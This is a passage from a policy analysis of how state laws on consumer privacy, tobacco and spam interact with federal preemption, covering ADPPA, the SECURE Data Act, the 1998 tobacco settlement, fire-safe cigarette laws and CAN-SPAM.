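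The law also limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. A company can loosen that limit by disclosing more purposes. Connecticut has the same test, and its attorney general called it an "exploitable standard".

Virginia went further than California in one respect, by requiring companies to get a person's consent before using sensitive data, such as health information or precise location. In California, people have to opt out of such uses.

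Some later states went further than Virginia. Maryland's 2024 law limits the data a company collects to what it needs to provide the product or service the customer requested, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Its drafters took the limit on collection from a federal bill that had failed two years earlier. Vermont's 2026 law is among the broadest in the country, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. But Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes that year's four new laws as generally following Virginia's approach.

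Twenty-three states now have consumer privacy laws. Published counts differ partly because four states passed theirs during 2026. The total was 19 in August 2025. Alabama and Oklahoma brought it to 21 by late April 2026, and Louisiana made it 22 by early June. Vermont became the 23rd on June 16, as LaCasse reported in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counts 24, apparently because it includes Florida. The Congressional Research Service excludes Florida because most of its law applies only to companies with at least $1 billion in global revenue. Nineteen of the 23 laws are in force, and the newest four take effect in 2027 and 2028.

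Because these laws are similar, the patchwork is cheaper to comply with. Byte Back observes that most states are converging on a common model, which gives companies some predictability. In the heater example's terms, each new state adds only a little to *F*. Companies would still like a single national law, but they have less reason than carmakers had to accept strict rules in exchange for one.

The spread of Virginia's law also gave Congress a second model. In 2018 California's was the only comprehensive state privacy law, so it was the obvious starting point for a federal one. By 2026 the sponsors of a federal bill weaker than California's law could point to many states, some led by Democrats and others by Republicans, that had already passed similar laws.

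### The 2022 bill and Speaker Pelosi

Federal privacy bills multiplied after California acted, but they stalled over the same two issues. Republicans and business groups wanted a federal law to preempt state laws, while Democrats and privacy groups wanted individuals to be able to sue companies that broke it. One early draft would have preempted all state laws "related to" data privacy or security except breach notification laws.

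The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 was a compromise that would have preempted much of state privacy law and let individuals sue for actual damages over a range of violations. In 2019, Kerry had doubted that any federal bill could include such a right to sue, because business opposed it so strongly.

The bill's most important rule limited what companies could do with data, whether or not a consumer objected. They could collect, use and share only what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product someone had requested, or to serve another purpose listed in the bill. For sensitive data, the standard was "strictly necessary". ADPPA also banned discrimination in the use of personal data and required companies to assess algorithms they used for important decisions about people. Its basic rules covered nonprofits and small businesses, while California's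 law exempts nonprofits and many small businesses.

ADPPA would have preempted state laws "covered" by its provisions, with exceptions that included general consumer protection, breach notification, civil rights, and health and employee privacy laws. California's agency could have enforced the federal law in place of the state one, but California would have lost its own versions of the main consumer rights, including the right to forbid the sale of data.

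In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents were California Democrats. The committee had rejected an amendment by one of them, Anna Eshoo, that would have made the bill a federal floor.

California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency then lobbied Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco. Just before Congress returned in September, Pelosi announced that she would not hold a vote on the bill as it stood, Duball reported in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. She said that it did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their own laws, and that states had to be free to respond to new technology.

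Pelosi asked for a new compromise on preemption, but two Republicans on the committee had already warned that they would reconsider their support if the preemption clause changed. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, objected that California "should not be dictating privacy and data security rules" for everyone else.

The Congress ended in January 2023 without a full House vote on ADPPA. The bill would also have had trouble in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted changes and had not agreed to support it.

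### The 2024 bill

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It kept ADPPA's main compromise by letting individuals sue while preempting state laws that its provisions covered, with much the same exceptions. It also required data brokers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and a later House draft added a way to tell all of them to delete a person's data.

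House Republican leaders objected to the bill, partly because it let individuals sue. Civil rights groups turned against it after its sponsors removed the rules on discrimination and algorithms. In June 2024 the committee canceled its vote shortly before the meeting, and the bill did not advance.

Preemption was a problem too. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, said in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) that some of the federal bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their own laws. That explanation fits ADPPA well, but APRA failed at least as much because of the right to sue and the missing civil rights provisions.

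### The SECURE Data Act

A working group of House Republicans began work on the next bill without Democrats in February 2025, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it as the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) on April 21, 2026. Its sponsors modeled it on the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds it closest to the narrower ones, such as those of Kentucky, Iowa, Tennessee, Utah and Alabama.

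| | California's law today | Virginia's law | ADPPA (2022) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a company may collect | What fits consumers' reasonable expectations | What it needs for purposes it has disclosed | What it needs to provide a requested product or serve a listed purpose | What it needs for purposes it has disclosed |
| Sensitive data | Consumers can restrict its use | Company needs consent | Only strictly necessary uses; consent to share it | Company needs consent |
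| Who can sue or penalize | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals over breaches only | Attorney general | FTC, state officials and individuals | FTC and state attorneys general |

Business groups welcomed the bill in a joint statement, *Business associations welcome federal data privacy legislation* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), saying it would end "a confusing patchwork" by building on protections that both parties had developed in the states. The technology policy think tank ITIF likewise described the state laws as a bipartisan consensus in *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026).

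Fitzgerald answered that the state laws were similar because of lobbying by large technology companies. Both explanations can be true. Legislators of both parties voted for the laws, but many were voting on versions of the same draft, so 20 similar laws are weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if each legislature had reached the same answer separately.

The bill is clearly weaker than California's or Maryland's law. It gives companies 45 days to fix any violation before an official can act against them. After a person's second request in a year, companies can charge for further requests or ignore them. The bill requires the secretary of commerce to study opt-out signals for three years but doesn't require companies to honor them. Fitzgerald also overstated the bill's weakness by telling Congress that it set a weaker standard than the weakest state law. Iowa and Utah put no general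 limit on data collection, and the bill's limit is slightly better than none, even though companies can loosen it.

At a committee hearing in June, subcommittee chairman Gus Bilirakis of Florida gave the best argument for a national law, which was that whether Americans' data has protection "depends entirely on which state they're in". More than half the states have no comprehensive privacy law, and the bill would give their residents rights they now lack. Even so, two Republicans questioned whether the bill's consent system would mean much in practice, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). One admitted to scrolling quickly through privacy policies and clicking "yes".

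### Why "relates to" preempts so much

ADPPA and APRA would have displaced state laws that they "covered", while the SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Courts give these two phrases very different meanings.

In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court held that federal law covers a subject only if it "substantially subsumes" that subject. A widow had sued a railroad after a train killed her husband at a road crossing, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices. Federal rules set maximum train speeds, so they covered and preempted the first claim. The federal manual on warning signs mostly described their size, color and shape. It did not cover the railroad's duty to provide adequate warnings, so the second claim survived.

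A state law is "related to" a federal subject if it has "a connection with" that subject or refers to it. The Supreme Court has called preemption clauses with this phrase "deliberately expansive". The fuel economy law that the Justice Department is using against California's carbon dioxide limits contains the same phrase. States have some defense, because the Court has said that a "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" connection may not be enough. Congress can also narrow the phrase. In one case, it had added a few words limiting a "related to" clause to the transport of property, and a state law on storing and disposing of towed cars was not preempted.

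California's deletion website for data brokers shows the difference. The SECURE Data Act would let people ask a company to delete their data and would create a basic register of data brokers, but it would not let people reach every broker with a single request. Under a "covered by" clause, California could argue that the federal law does not cover such requests. Under "relates to", it would very probably lose, because its website is plainly connected with both deletion and data brokers.

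Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would also invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, children's online safety and breach notification. This is an opponent's reading, and courts might find some of those laws too remotely connected to the bill to be preempted. Still, the risk to breach notification laws is notable because earlier bills with broad preemption preserved them. Breach notification was California's first privacy success, and the bill could override it in every state that copied California's law.

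The SECURE Data Act is unlikely to become law. It was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing any comprehensive privacy bill in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Democrats then won both houses in November. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Pallone is in line to chair the committee that would handle a successor, Bracy reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Pallone helped write ADPPA, so something like it may return. Any such bill would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and those votes will probably depend on preemption.

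### Whether California cost the country a better law

Kerry argued in late 2022 that Californians, out of pride in their own law, were about to block a stronger national one, ADPPA. Three groups, including EPIC, had compared ADPPA with California's law on 25 points and judged ADPPA stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal. Forty-eight civil rights and advocacy organizations wrote to Pelosi in support of the bill. Two leading privacy scholars, Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, also thought ADPPA was stronger, although they would have preferred it to leave room for state laws.

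These groups do not usually welcome preemption. EPIC disliked the preemption clauses in both ADPPA and APRA but supported the bills because their rules were mostly stronger than existing state law. It opposes the SECURE Data Act, which combines weaker rules with broader preemption.

California officials disputed the comparison. Their privacy agency called ADPPA "a Trojan horse", and Mactaggart's organization warned that women who came to California for abortions would lose protection from investigators in their home states. Kerry replied that this protection came from a separate criminal statute, which ADPPA would not have changed. ADPPA was also stricter about police access, since it would have let companies hand over data only where a statute authorized it. California's law lets them do so when they reasonably believe that someone may have broken the law. Kerry's argument was more persuasive,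 and the case that ADPPA was stronger than California's law in 2022 is convincing.

The officials also asked for a federal floor because a ceiling would stop states from later improving on the federal rules. Kerry partly agreed, conceding that California's law might adapt better to new technology because the state's agency has broad power to write new rules, whereas ADPPA gave the FTC narrower tasks.

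California has kept adding protections since then. Its agency wrote rules that tie data collection to consumers' reasonable expectations, which fixed much of the weakness Kerry had criticized. The legislature created the deletion website, and from 2027 it will require browsers to offer opt-out signals. ADPPA would have provided some of this, since it included a national registry for telling data brokers to delete information and directed the FTC to set up common opt-out tools. But California now also makes brokers disclose whether they sell data to developers of generative AI, a need the House committee could hardly have foreseen when it voted on ADPPA four months before ChatGPT appeared.

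States with no comprehensive privacy law have the same worry. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reported that the consumer protection office in Hawaii, one of those states, opposed the SECURE Data Act because a federal ceiling on state protections would keep the legislature from passing stronger ones later.

Kerry asked whether the source of a right matters if its substance is the same. It matters when governments change, because an administration opposed to privacy rules could tell the FTC to stop enforcing a federal law that still blocked state laws. States already face this problem with greenhouse gases from cars. ADPPA would have partly addressed it by letting individuals and state officials enforce the law without the FTC. Only Congress could have weakened ADPPA's main rules, which would normally have taken 60 votes in the Senate.

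Fitzgerald defended floors by arguing that most federal privacy laws are already floors and have not led to a flood of state laws. But the Congressional Research Service found that states have increasingly added their own requirements on top of federal privacy laws. Companies therefore have good reason to doubt that a floor would give them uniform rules, and without uniform rules they gain little from a federal law.

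California's opposition was enough to prevent a House vote that ADPPA would probably have won, but it is less clear that it prevented a national law. After passing the House, the bill would still have needed Cantwell's support and 60 votes in the Senate. Her sponsorship of APRA two years later suggests that she could accept preemption on the right terms, so a deal was possible but far from certain.

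Rejecting the 2022 bill, ADPPA, has hurt people outside California most. Californians kept their law and have since improved it. ADPPA would have given strong rights to people in the 27 states without a comprehensive law. They still have no such rights, and the federal bill that Congress took up in 2026 offered them much less than ADPPA did.

Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, suggested to Duball in 2022 that, as a compromise, Congress could preempt state privacy laws for five or ten years and then let states exceed the federal rules. The 2020 refrigerant law had used a similar temporary bar. Companies would have uniform rules during that period, and California could go further once it ended. But the state would first have to suspend much of its own law and trust a later Congress not to extend the ban.

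## Tobacco: warnings, lawsuits, fire-safe cigarettes and the age of sale

State action against tobacco had four different outcomes. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning label, which displaced the stronger warnings that regulators and states were preparing. In 1998 state lawsuits produced nationwide limits on cigarette marketing, months after a bill to impose such limits had failed in the Senate. All 50 states came to require fire-safe cigarettes without a federal law. State laws raising the age of sale to 21 led to a federal law in 2019, which left states free to go further.

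### The warning label of 1965

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General reported that smoking was hazardous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". According to the Supreme Court's account in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the FTC then issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases", and several states, including New York, moved to regulate cigarette labels and advertising.

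At Congress's request the FTC postponed its rule, and in July 1965 Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The Act required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", which did not mention cancer or death. It barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements.

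Congress said it wanted to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. The cigarette warning was much weaker than the one a federal agency had already adopted, whereas the first federal exhaust limits stayed close to California's. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted by History.com's Jordan Friedman, called the 1965 rules "very weak" and said the industry's overall strategy was to get Congress to preempt regulators.

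As the 1969 deadline approached, the FTC revived its proposal for warnings in advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials on radio and television, and California's state senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which changed the warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned broadcast advertising. The FTC had to wait until 1971 to act on other advertisements, and extended the warning to print in 1972.

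States already could not require health statements in cigarette advertisements, and the 1969 law went further by barring them from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion.

The expiry date in the 1965 law probably explains much of the improvement in federal rules. It gave regulators a reason to prepare stronger rules and forced Congress to return to the subject while the regulators were ready to act. The 1969 bar on state advertising rules had no expiry date, and Congress did not loosen it for 40 years.

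### What the Supreme Court left to the states

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette makers under New Jersey law, and the companies argued that the federal labeling laws protected them from liability for anything they had done since 1965.

The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the 1965 law preempted only warnings required by legislatures and agencies, not lawsuits for damages. The justices disagreed about the broader wording of the 1969 law. Four of them, whose opinion decided the outcome, reasoned that a duty enforced through damages also counts as a "requirement" under that law. The law therefore preempted claims that the companies' later advertisements should have contained more or clearer warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied, conspired to hide the facts or broken an express promise about safety. The surviving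 claims rest on general duties, such as the duty not to deceive, or on promises the companies chose to make. Three other justices would have allowed all the claims, and two would have barred them all.

In 1999, the Massachusetts attorney general banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and required indoor advertisements in shops near them to be at least five feet above the floor. The state argued that these rules concerned where children might see advertisements, not what the advertisements said about health. In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the 1969 federal law preempted the rules for cigarettes, because protecting children from cigarette advertising was a concern about smoking and health and the law covered an advertisement's location as well as its content.

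The preemption ruling covered only cigarettes, but the Court struck down the same restrictions on cigar and smokeless tobacco advertising under the First Amendment. The 1,000-foot rule covered so much of the state's cities that it amounted to a near-total ban in some areas. The Court said the five-foot rule was unlikely to work because children shorter than that can look up. The Court upheld rules requiring shops to keep tobacco out of customers' reach.

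The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) adds a third case, from 2008. By 5 votes to 4, the Court let smokers in Maine sue over the claim that "light" cigarettes were less harmful, because they were alleging deception. After these rulings, the states' position was as follows:

| State action on cigarettes | Did federal law allow it? |
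|---|---|
| Requiring a different health warning on packs | No |
| Restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons | No |
| Damages because advertisements lacked a stronger warning | No |
| Damages for fraud or a broken promise | Yes |
| Zoning rules that treat all advertisements alike | Yes |
| Banning sales to minors or smoking in public places | Yes |

### The 1997 deal that needed Congress

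Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. More than 40 states eventually sued. Individual smokers had almost always lost their lawsuits against the companies, partly because juries held them responsible for their choice to smoke. The jury in the Cipollone case had assigned 80% of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone. States could argue that this defense didn't apply to them, because they had paid for the treatment but hadn't made the choice to smoke.

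The states' legal theory was new, and no court tested it in a completed trial. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, were skeptical of it. Viscusi had earlier estimated that smoking saved money overall, because smokers die younger and collect less in pensions and nursing home care. Mississippi called this argument "ghoulish" and asked its court to exclude it before the companies had made it.

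In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general agreed on a $368 billion national settlement. It needed an act of Congress because the companies wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages, and the attorneys general could not sign away individual smokers' rights.

In Congress, a bill sponsored by Senator John McCain then raised the price to $516 billion and put no cap on the companies' liability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million fighting the bill. On June 17, 1998, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 it needed (Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*). Senators then voted 53 to 46 against waiving a budget objection, which sent the bill back to committee for good, as California Healthline reported in *Parliamentary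 Move Finally Kills Senate Bill*.

### The terms of the 1998 settlement

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had the most advanced cases and settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 states signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with the four largest cigarette makers.

The companies agreed to pay these states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the country. Each year's payment rises and falls with cigarette sales, so it works like a tax. Viscusi and Hersch put the cost at 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007, or 40 cents including the four separate settlements. At 40 cents, a pack-a-day smoker would have paid about $146 a year if the companies passed on the full amount. The companies also funded a $250 million foundation and a $1.45 billion public education program, according to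 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*).

Under the marketing limits, companies had 150 days to take down their billboards and their advertisements on buses and trains. They could no longer use cartoons such as Joe Camel, sell clothing with cigarette brand names, pay to place their products in films, or put a brand name on a concert or a sports team. They could give out free samples only in places that excluded minors. They also promised not to lobby against certain state and local bills meant to keep tobacco from young people.

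### Why a contract succeeded where the Senate bill failed

*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the 1998 agreement a "much watered-down" version of the earlier deal. Dropping the hardest terms made the agreement possible. The companies gave up their demand for protection from private lawsuits, and the states accepted less money and no new powers for federal regulators. Attorneys general could agree to the remaining terms by themselves, so the settlement did not need an act of Congress or 60 votes in the Senate.

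The companies thought they could do without that protection. They had an unblemished record in lawsuits by individual smokers. Their share prices had also risen on news that the state cases might settle, because investors expected a settlement to end the threat from litigation. Viscusi and Hersch note that this expectation proved quite wrong.

A contract also avoided both legal obstacles that Massachusetts met in *Lorillard*. Each company waived any claim that the agreement's terms violated its constitutional rights, including free speech. Federal preemption was not a serious obstacle either, because the 1969 law covers only requirements "imposed under State law". The four justices in *Cipollone* had reasoned that a company's voluntary commitment is not imposed by the state. The settlement removed cigarette billboards throughout Massachusetts, while the Supreme Court struck down the state's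 regulation banning them near schools.

Companies that did not sign the settlement could have undercut those that did. To prevent this, states passed laws requiring nonsigning manufacturers, including new ones, to pay a similar amount per pack into a fund. More than 45 companies eventually joined the agreement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

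The tobacco agreement has also proved much harder to leave than the Clean Truck Partnership, which truck makers sued to escape after two years. State courts entered the tobacco terms as consent decrees, which are binding court orders. The tobacco companies also benefited from the deal because the states dropped their claims, whereas the truck makers had faced no comparable lawsuits.

Viscusi and Hersch object that a small group of attorneys general in effect imposed a national tax and regulations without a vote in any legislature or the usual public rulemaking process. William Pryor, then Alabama's deputy attorney general, had advised the state not to sue partly for this reason, although Alabama later joined the settlement and took its share. This is a fair criticism of how the states reached the agreement. The approach also has a practical limit, because few industries face state claims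 large enough to make them accept such terms.

### What the settlement did to smoking

The best evidence from the years after the settlement is Sloan and Trogdon's *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (2004), which modeled people's decisions to smoke using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the state settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people aged 21 to 64. Most of the effect came from higher prices, though other parts of the settlements seemed to matter for younger smokers.

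Smoking fell further over the longer term. The attorneys general report that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019. Regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The settlement was not the only cause, because governments also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in many public places. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* argues that the settlement "facilitated and coincided with" other policies. That overlap makes its separate effect hard to measure.

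### How a fire-safe cigarette works

Cigarettes start more fatal fires in the United States than anything else. An ordinary cigarette keeps burning when someone drops it on a sofa or falls asleep holding it. A fire-safe cigarette has thicker bands of paper at intervals along its length, which restrict the flow of oxygen and absorb heat. If nobody is puffing on it when the burning tip reaches a band, the cigarette usually goes out.

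Members of Congress first proposed a federal standard for fire-safe cigarettes in 1974, 26 years before any state passed a law requiring them. A federal committee confirmed in the 1980s that such cigarettes were feasible. New York assemblyman Pete Grannis introduced a state bill in 1984, according to a Harvard study hosted by the State of Maine. In August 2000, New York passed a law that required cigarettes to be "substantially less likely" to start a fire and left the state's fire prevention office to decide what that meant.

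The office worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which had already developed an early version of a suitable test. NIST's *Standard reference cigarettes for quality control of ignition test results (2000s)* describes how it works:

1. A technician places a lit cigarette on a stack of paper, which absorbs heat much as a mattress or chair would.
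2. The technician records whether the cigarette goes out early or burns to the end.
3. The laboratory repeats this with 40 cigarettes of the same type.
4. The type passes if at least 30 of the 40 go out before burning their full length.

A cigarette can therefore pass even if a quarter of the samples burn to the end. "Fire-safe" means only that a cigarette is less likely to start a fire. NIST also supplied a reference cigarette with known burning properties, so that a company's laboratory and the state's could check that their results matched.

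### From New York to all 50 states

New York's standard took effect on June 28, 2004. The state had accounted for 4.3% of American cigarette sales in 2002, which made it too large a market to abandon, according to Convenience Store News' *Reynolds Tobacco Wary of Fire-Safe Cigarettes*. But it was not large enough to make the companies change every cigarette they sold, so they made two versions, as the heater manufacturer did when only one state had a rule. Soon after the law took effect, the Harvard researchers tested brands bought in New York, California and Massachusetts. About 10% of the New York cigarettes burned to the end, compared with almost all of those from the other two states.

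That changed as other states copied the law. Sixteen governors signed fire-safe cigarette bills in 2007, bringing the total to 22 states, including tobacco-growing Kentucky and North Carolina. Late that year R.J. Reynolds, the country's second-largest cigarette maker, announced it would convert all its brands nationwide by the end of 2009. The president of the National Fire Protection Association, which had coordinated the campaign for state laws, called the state movement the "tipping point" (Fire Engineering's *NFPA applauds product-wide switch to ‘fire-safe’ cigarettes*).

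The economics support this explanation. Changing the paper added little to the cost of each cigarette, while selling different versions in a growing number of states required separate stocks and deliveries. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had predicted that distributing several types would become so "fragmented, inefficient, and costly" that companies would settle on the compliant one. The states also used the same test, so each new law reduced the market for ordinary cigarettes without requiring a different fire-safe version. The states chose this uniformity voluntarily, whereas section 177 requires it of states that copy California's car standards.

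Liggett planned to convert all its domestic brands to fire-safe cigarettes from January 2009 (Convenience Store News, *Liggett Group to Make All Cigarettes Fire Safe*). Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, did not initially commit to converting every brand. Representative Edward Markey wrote to its parent company, Altria, and to Lorillard, urging them to follow Reynolds (Office of Ed Markey, *Self-Extinguishing Technology Could Help Prevent Fires, Damage*). State laws soon required fire-safe cigarettes regardless of the companies' plans. Wyoming was the last state to pass such a law, and its requirement took effect in July 2011 (ASTM International, *ASTM Fire Safety Performance Standard Provides Basis for Safety Testing*, 2016).

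Congress never passed a fire-safe cigarette law. A federal bill failed as late as 2006, and Reynolds said it had opposed federal legislation because the proposals would still have let states set different rules (Convenience Store News' *States Push Fire-Safe Cigarettes*). The states then adopted matching rules, which gave the company most of the uniformity it wanted without preemption.

Fire-safe cigarettes are the closest American case of a state product standard becoming national. Unlike California's car and appliance standards, New York's cigarette standard became binding nationwide through state law alone. This also makes it durable, because opponents would have to repeal it in all 50 states or persuade Congress to override those laws to bring ordinary cigarettes back to the whole country. Manufacturers have little reason to try.

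### What happened to cigarette fires

NIST reports that deaths from cigarette fires fell by 40% in New York. Five other studies, using state or federal data, found an average decline of 30%.

*Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) compared each state's death rate from home fires of any cause before and after its law took effect. The laws were associated with a 19% reduction after adjusting for demographic differences between states.

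The 19% figure is probably too high to attribute to the cigarettes alone. If smoking caused a quarter of home fire deaths, a 30% cut in those deaths would reduce the total by only 7.5%. To reduce it by 19%, the new cigarettes would have had to prevent about three-quarters of deaths in smoking-related fires, even though a cigarette can fail a quarter of the time and still pass the test. Other fire safety improvements in the same years probably account for part of the decline. Falling smoking rates may also have contributed to the 30% and 40% figures, but the case that the laws saved lives is still strong.

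The laws unintentionally weakened fire tests for mattresses and furniture. Laboratories ran these tests with ordinary cigarettes, so when the cigarettes became less likely to start fires, materials that had failed began to pass. NIST had to create another reference cigarette that burned like those sold in 1992, and the furniture tests now require it or an equivalent.

### Raising the age of sale to 21

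In *Lorillard*, the Supreme Court had left states the power to regulate who may buy tobacco. Most states set the minimum age at 18. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its age to 21 in 2005, and New York City voted to do the same in 2013. In 2015, Hawaii became the first state to set the age at 21, and California followed in 2016. By December 2019, 19 states, the District of Columbia and hundreds of cities and counties had passed laws setting the age at 21.

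Tobacco companies had long resisted a higher minimum age, but in 2019 Altria, the largest cigarette maker, and Juul, the largest e-cigarette maker, publicly supported a national minimum of 21. Teenage vaping had risen sharply, and both companies were under pressure to show that they did not want underage customers. Some health groups suspected that the companies also hoped to prevent bans on flavored products, which would have reduced their sales more than a higher age would.

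Two senators from tobacco states, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Tim Kaine of Virginia, introduced a federal bill in May 2019 to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Congress put the new age into a large spending package, which President Trump signed on December 20. It applied immediately to cigarettes, e-cigarettes and other tobacco products in every state.

The law set a federal floor by applying the strictest age then common among the states to the other 31, and it let states add tougher penalties or a higher age. The industry could accept varying age limits more easily than varying rules on the product itself, because a manufacturer can sell the same cigarette in a state with an age limit of 18 and a state with a limit of 21. Shops check customers' ages, and each shop has to follow only the rules where it is located. In the heater example's terms, differing age limits added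 almost nothing to *F*, so the companies had little to gain from preemption.

### The division of powers in the 2009 Act

Congress had already settled how Washington and the states would share most other powers over tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had not given it the authority. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the agency broad powers over how companies make and market tobacco (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, 2009). Viscusi and Hersch trace the law to the failed attempt to turn the 1997 settlement into legislation, so the state lawsuits contributed to a federal statute as well as a contract. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law, while several smaller rivals opposed it.

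The Act bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements on tobacco product standards, labels, manufacturing practices or the approval of new products. States may still set stricter rules on who can buy tobacco, where shops can sell it and where people can use it, and may ban sales altogether. Congress also preserved state fire safety standards, although these govern how companies make cigarettes. By then nearly every state had such a standard, and the industry was already switching to fire-safe cigarettes.

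Congress also loosened the 1969 bar on state advertising rules. The amended *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (GovInfo, 2020) lets states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising for health reasons, but not its content. Massachusetts could therefore readopt its 1,000-foot rule under the Act, though the rule would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

States still cannot strengthen the warnings on cigarette packs. The 2009 Act required new warnings, including "Smoking can kill you", and pictures to go with them. A federal appeals court struck down FDA's first set of pictures in 2012 on free speech grounds, and no state could require its own warning instead.

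The line between a product standard and a sales rule is sometimes unclear. Massachusetts and California have banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, which the 2009 Act exempted from its ban on flavored cigarettes. Tobacco companies argued that a similar ban in Los Angeles County was a product standard because it depended on what was in the cigarette. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2022, holding that the county had regulated what shops could sell and left manufacturers free to make what they liked. FDA proposed a national menthol ban the same year, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, so menthol cigarettes remain legal to sell except where a state or local government has banned them.

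## Spam and genetically modified food: state laws replaced by weaker federal ones

In 1965 Congress headed off strong cigarette warnings by requiring a mild one. Similarly, it later replaced two strict state laws with weaker federal ones. In December 2003 it overrode California's ban on unsolicited email advertising 16 days before the ban was due to begin. In July 2016 it overrode Vermont's labels for genetically modified food four weeks after they became compulsory.

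### California's consent rule for email

Nevada passed the first state law on spam, or unsolicited commercial email, in 1997, and 38 states had one by late 2003. Spam still grew from 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half by 2003, according to the U.S. Congress's estimate in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*.

California already required advertisers to mark unsolicited messages "ADV:" when Governor Gray Davis signed a much stricter law, SB 186, on September 23, 2003. As FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* explains, it banned unsolicited advertisements sent from California or to a Californian address unless the recipient had expressly agreed to receive them or already did business with the advertiser. Recipients, internet providers and the attorney general could all sue, according to ClickZ's *Calif. Enacts Tough Anti-Spam Law*.

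The bill's author, state senator Kevin Murray, hoped it would become a model for others. He wanted to target the companies advertised in spam as well as the senders, because the companies were easier to find. "If they have to use Visa or MasterCard, we can get the money," CBS News quoted him as saying.

An email address doesn't show where its owner lives. A marketer could ask its own customers where they lived, but not strangers whose addresses it had bought. Running a separate Californian version was therefore close to impossible, so *F*, in the heater example's terms, was enormous. Marketers would have had to get consent from nearly everyone in the country or risk being sued in California.

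### How CAN-SPAM compares with SB 186

Marketers "aggressively lobbied Congress to accelerate final passage" of a federal law before California's SB 186 took effect, according to *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003). Congress passed the federal law, CAN-SPAM, on December 8, 2003, and President Bush signed it on December 16 (Holland & Knight, 2003). Both laws took effect on January 1, 2004. According to FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes*, CAN-SPAM had so much industry support because it preempted state laws.

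| | SB 186 | CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited advertisements | Illegal without consent or an existing business relationship | Legal until the recipient opts out; the sender then has 10 business days to stop |
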